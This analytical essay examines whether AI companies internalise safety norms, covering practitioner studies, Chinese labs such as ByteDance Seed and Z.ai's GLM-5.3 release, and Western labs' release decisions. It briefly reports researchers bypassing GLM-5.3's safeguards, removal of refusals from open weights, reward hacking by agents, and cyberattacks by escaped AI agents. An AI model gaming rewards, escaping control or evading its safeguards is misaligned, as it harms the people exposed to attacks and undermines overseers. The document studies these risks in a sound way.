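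Companies have become better organised over that period. In the early studies, staff typically tested for unfair bias after a public scandal or because one colleague cared about it. Studies from 2023 onwards describe specialised jobs, regular testing and internal oversight boards. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets.

More than 120 of the papers report that companies give this work lower priority than developing and launching products. Practitioners describe severely understaffed teams that have to fit their tests into product teams' schedules. In several studies, leaders resisted the work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Some employees choose other projects for this reason, and many who stay report stress and burnout.

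Under this pressure, rules can turn into paperwork. Practitioners feared that their reviews were becoming "check-the-box" exercises, and several studies found that teams wrote documentation only to satisfy a requirement. In fields already covered by anti-discrimination or privacy laws, such as finance and recruitment, companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it. This symbolic compliance can result from a lack of time as easily as from a wish to keep up appearances.

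Poor communication between departments adds to the problem. Deng and colleagues cite five interview studies, published between 2021 and 2024, in which many product managers and compliance staff felt unprepared to explain governance goals in terms developers could act on. A rule from a drafting committee would normally reach engineers through these managers and compliance staff.

Bughin (2024), one of the studies in the review, found a similar difficulty in a survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. Their companies struggled to apply the responsible AI guidelines that large technology firms had published, mainly because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of developing a model.

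In another study in the review, Vaast (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They thought people in their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Interviewing the same people twice rules out a change in the sample as the explanation. However, the interviews recorded what practitioners noticed around them, which may differ from what their companies released.

Many practitioners cite the risk of breaking a law to persuade managers to fund work that the practitioners already believe in. A company can therefore respond to a rule both because its engineers accept the norm and because its executives fear the fine. The rule may improve practice by giving the engineers a stronger argument, even if it convinces nobody new that the norm is right.

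Employees on drafting committees could help these colleagues by telling them early what a rule will require. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who worked with policy experts, including some involved in drafting the EU AI Act, to make their testing tools fit the law. But the review does not compare companies that helped write rules with companies that did not, so it cannot show that taking part in drafting improves practice.

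The review depends heavily on what people say about their own work. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the papers, with an average of 27 participants, and only two papers reported controlled experiments. Five of the nine reviewers work for Microsoft, though their conclusions are not favorable to the industry. The research covers fairness and explainability more than severe risks such as loss of control. Only nine papers include participants from Asia.

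### Safety as a compliance duty in China

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) is an account by visitors to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In it, Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society writes that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and not as a research priority of their own. Developers follow government rules and already find them burdensome. Graylin found little attention to the misuse of AI for biological or chemical attacks, and almost none within the labs to losing control of AI.

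This is weak evidence. Graylin does not name the people behind these statements or say how many there were, so nobody can tell whether they train models or handle public relations. Several also argued that American limits on chip exports make AI less safe, because labs short of computing power have less of it for testing. They may be right, but a company that wants more chips has an obvious reason to tell an American visitor so. Graylin's account is more believable because it matches the public record. China's filing tests concentrate on content, and leading Chinese developers had not published safety frameworks by mid-2026.

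Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, was more hopeful. He says the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory treats safety as an engineering problem and tests models throughout their development. The two accounts are compatible, since Triolo's evidence comes mainly from research institutes and Graylin's from companies. Triolo also found little public evidence that the laboratory has legal authority to demand access to other developers' models before release.

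Chinese safety research grew from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026, according to a Concordia AI database cited in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. This gives companies more trained people to hire, but the number of papers is not evidence that any company changed a model.

### ByteDance's new safety department

Graylin's description fits less well with a department that ByteDance's AI research arm, Seed, set up in October 2026. The department works on alignment, which means making models behave as people intend, and prepares for severe risks. The journalist 杨 (2026), in *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险* ("ByteDance Seed Sets Up Safety and Alignment Department, Focusing on Agent Safety and Frontier Risks"), reports that Chinese labs had mostly placed such work within company-wide compliance systems. Seed is reportedly the first frontier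 lab in China to give it a separate department. The department's head reports directly to the head of Seed, and the department absorbed the existing Responsible AI team and part of the chat team.

Safety staff at ByteDance now work closer to the people who train its models. According to iFeng's *字节跳动Seed成立AGI安全新部门，全球招募10位研究员* (2026) ("ByteDance Seed Sets Up New AGI Safety Department, Recruiting 10 Researchers Worldwide"), Seed's new department will write rules for model behaviour, look for safer methods at each stage of training, and have models attack one another automatically to find weaknesses. Seed promised the department the same level of resources as frontier model research.

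Seed's stated reason is partly commercial, since it regards safety as a core ability that determines whether customers can use a model on a large scale. This reasoning may help the department survive a change of leadership, but could also leave less support for work on dangers that customers never notice. The duties 杨 lists include evaluation, training and monitoring, but not the power to stop a release.

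A department's name is also a poor guide to its work. In August, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) described a different ByteDance unit, which has "safety" in its title but mostly finds, generates and cleans training data.

ByteDance is on neither list of drafting units for China's generative AI requirements, so helping to draft them cannot explain its decision. 杨 mentions recent cyberattacks by escaped AI agents as background, and these may have mattered more.

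### The staged release of GLM-5.3

In August 2026, Z.ai, which helped draft the first version of those requirements, announced GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities, but delayed publishing the weights that would let anyone run and modify it. iFeng's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) ("Zhipu Open-Sources GLM-5.3 Weights, Focusing on Agentic Coding and Cyber Defence") reports that the company released them on 28 August, after two extra weeks of safety evaluation. A researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). China's standard requires no test of hacking ability, so Z.ai went beyond it.

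In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers published the work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so another evaluator's figures would be useful.

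Stronger safeguards would also have had limited effect once the weights were public. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Someone running a downloaded copy can leave out the screening and monitoring, and can retrain the model to stop refusing. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control such changes. The licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service.

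It is unclear whether any result from the two weeks of extra evaluation would have stopped the release, because the model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives no results from the safety evaluation and no score at which Z.ai would have kept the weights private. Z.ai writes in the card that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" and presents it as one of the model's two main improvements. GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 exploitation tasks within six hours, compared with 39 for its predecessor.

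In October 2026, Concordia AI reported on how DeepSeek mitigates "reward hacking", in which an AI agent finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. This work goes beyond China's filing tests, which do not cover the behaviour. But DeepSeek would have reason to do it even if it cared only about sales, because reward hacking also makes an agent a worse product.

### Staff and release decisions at Western labs

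OpenAI's experience shows why ByteDance's promise of resources needs checking. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "Superalignment" team to study how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received that much. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

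The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to provide one.

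People who resign in protest or sign open letters are unlikely to be typical of their colleagues. Their actions show that some employees held to safety norms even when this hurt their careers, while their managers decided otherwise. Even if some staff accept these norms, this may therefore have little effect on what a company releases. Chinese engineers would probably risk more by criticising their employers in public, so their silence would not show that they were satisfied.

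Written authority to delay a release does not guarantee that anyone will use it. In September 2024, OpenAI gave a board committee the power to hold back a model until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Yet investigators found that OpenAI let training continue in May 2026 despite unusual communications during testing. As with Boeing's engineers, some employees had seen a warning sign, but work continued. The committee's power concerned releases and may not have covered a model still in training.

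Fasano and colleagues write that in April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself, only to trusted defenders. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic gave up some sales, but it gained publicity and may have avoided blame for an attack. It could limit access because it keeps its weights private, whereas Z.ai competes partly by giving its weights away.

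Restrictions later that year are weaker evidence of the companies' own norms. Expert Insights' *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos* reports that in June OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6, citing a US government request, and that Anthropic restricted two newer models after the government intervened.

### Conduct beyond the letter of the rule

An engineer who accepts the purpose of the refusal test will do work that the standard does not require and that would not appear in the company's filing. The engineer might write harder questions, try the tricks real users are likely to try, and report a dangerous answer even if the official score is safely above 95%.

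The company has internalised the norm only if its managers also give the engineer time for this work and postpone a launch when the results are bad. The practice should continue after the engineer leaves, because if it stops, the company was relying on one employee's values.

Companies already hold much of the evidence on whether safety tests affect releases. Their internal records should show when testers reported a problem, what the company changed and whether it delayed the launch. An auditor who found that serious problems never delayed a launch would have good reason to doubt that the tests could block a release.

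Researchers would also need these records to compare companies that helped draft a test with similar companies that did not. They could ask engineers at each company what danger the test is meant to detect. If engineers at the companies that helped draft it know only the pass mark, their colleagues on the drafting committee probably told them little else.
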